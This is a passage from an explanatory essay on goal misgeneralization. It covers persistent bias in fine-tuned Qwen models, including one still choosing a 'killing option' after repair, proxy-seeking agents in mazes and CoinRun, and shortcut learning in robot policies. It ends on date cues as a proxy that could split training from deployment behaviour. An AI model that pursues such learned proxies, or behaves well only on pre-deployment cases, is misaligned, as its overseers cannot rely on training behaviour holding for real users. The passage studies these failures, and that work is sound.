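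The same is true of the repairs. After the researchers trained the biased models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers, Qwen2.5-3B stopped contradicting its own reasoning on the mathematics questions, but Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered less well. On 50 questions about other subjects, two of the smaller model's three versions still chose A about 84% of the time, and it still picked the killing option in 70% of samples. The 84% figure comes from a small test and the 70% figure from a single prompt, but both match the pattern in the mixing experiment, where the correction didn't carry over to contexts the harmless data omitted.

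What a model learns early in training can persist through later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested four models on 144 simulated tasks that required tools. It found that 84% of the gains from safety training remained after the models were further trained for helpfulness, although the researchers had expected a dramatic loss. Brown and Young likewise found that values an agent learned in a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different target. This persistence helps if pretraining and early fine-tuning instil the intended goal, but hurts if they instil a proxy for it.

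Small corrections have the same weakness as Group DRO, since nobody can add the right situations without knowing the proxy. It is also hard to predict which proxy a system will favour. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained to find a yellow line favoured colour over shape, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The agents in Brown and Young's mazes generally favoured shape.

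### Varied training and the proxies it can't break

Developers may not need to identify the proxy if training is varied enough to include, by chance, situations where pursuing it doesn't serve the intended goal. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. After training on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples even when all the monsters were gone. After training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, it behaved almost exactly like an agent trained on 200-step episodes, the length used in the test.

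The variety has to separate the proxy from the goal, though. CoinRun's levels varied in layout and obstacles, but this did not separate the coin from the right-hand end. Robots show the same problem at a larger scale. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on more than a million robot episodes from many collections. Told to put a spoon on a towel, three of these models instead picked up a can of coke, a task from a different collection. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a robot model on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and a second filmed from viewpoint B. Given the second instruction from viewpoint A, the model carried out the first.

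To explain this, they measure how much an irrelevant factor v, such as the camera's viewpoint, reveals about the task u. For two equally large collections that share no viewpoints or tasks, the normalized mutual information is

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two collections, measured in bits. With one viewpoint and one task in each, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and Ī falls to a third. The viewpoint then narrows the task to four, and a model has to use the instruction to choose among them. But it has still never seen a task from the other collection from that viewpoint. Only overlap between the collections removes that gap, which is why adding more separate collections may not help.

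Varied training may not be enough to make safe behaviour carry over to new tasks as well as skill does. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared models that learned from a teacher who carried out tasks safely with models that learned from one who ignored safety. The two behaviours were about equally easy to learn on the training tasks, but safe behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new ones. The paper attributes this at least partly to the complicated relation between a task and what counts as doing it safely, and suggests that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough.

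Time is the proxy that varied training data are least able to separate from the intended goal, because all the data predate deployment. The goals "behave well" and "behave well on anything from before the cutoff" therefore fit the data equally well. Updating the model each year doesn't solve the problem, as the experiment with year labels shows on a small scale. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest removing cues about the date from prompts, but this works only if the model can't infer the date from the task itself, as it could from a question about this month's news or the newest version of a software library.
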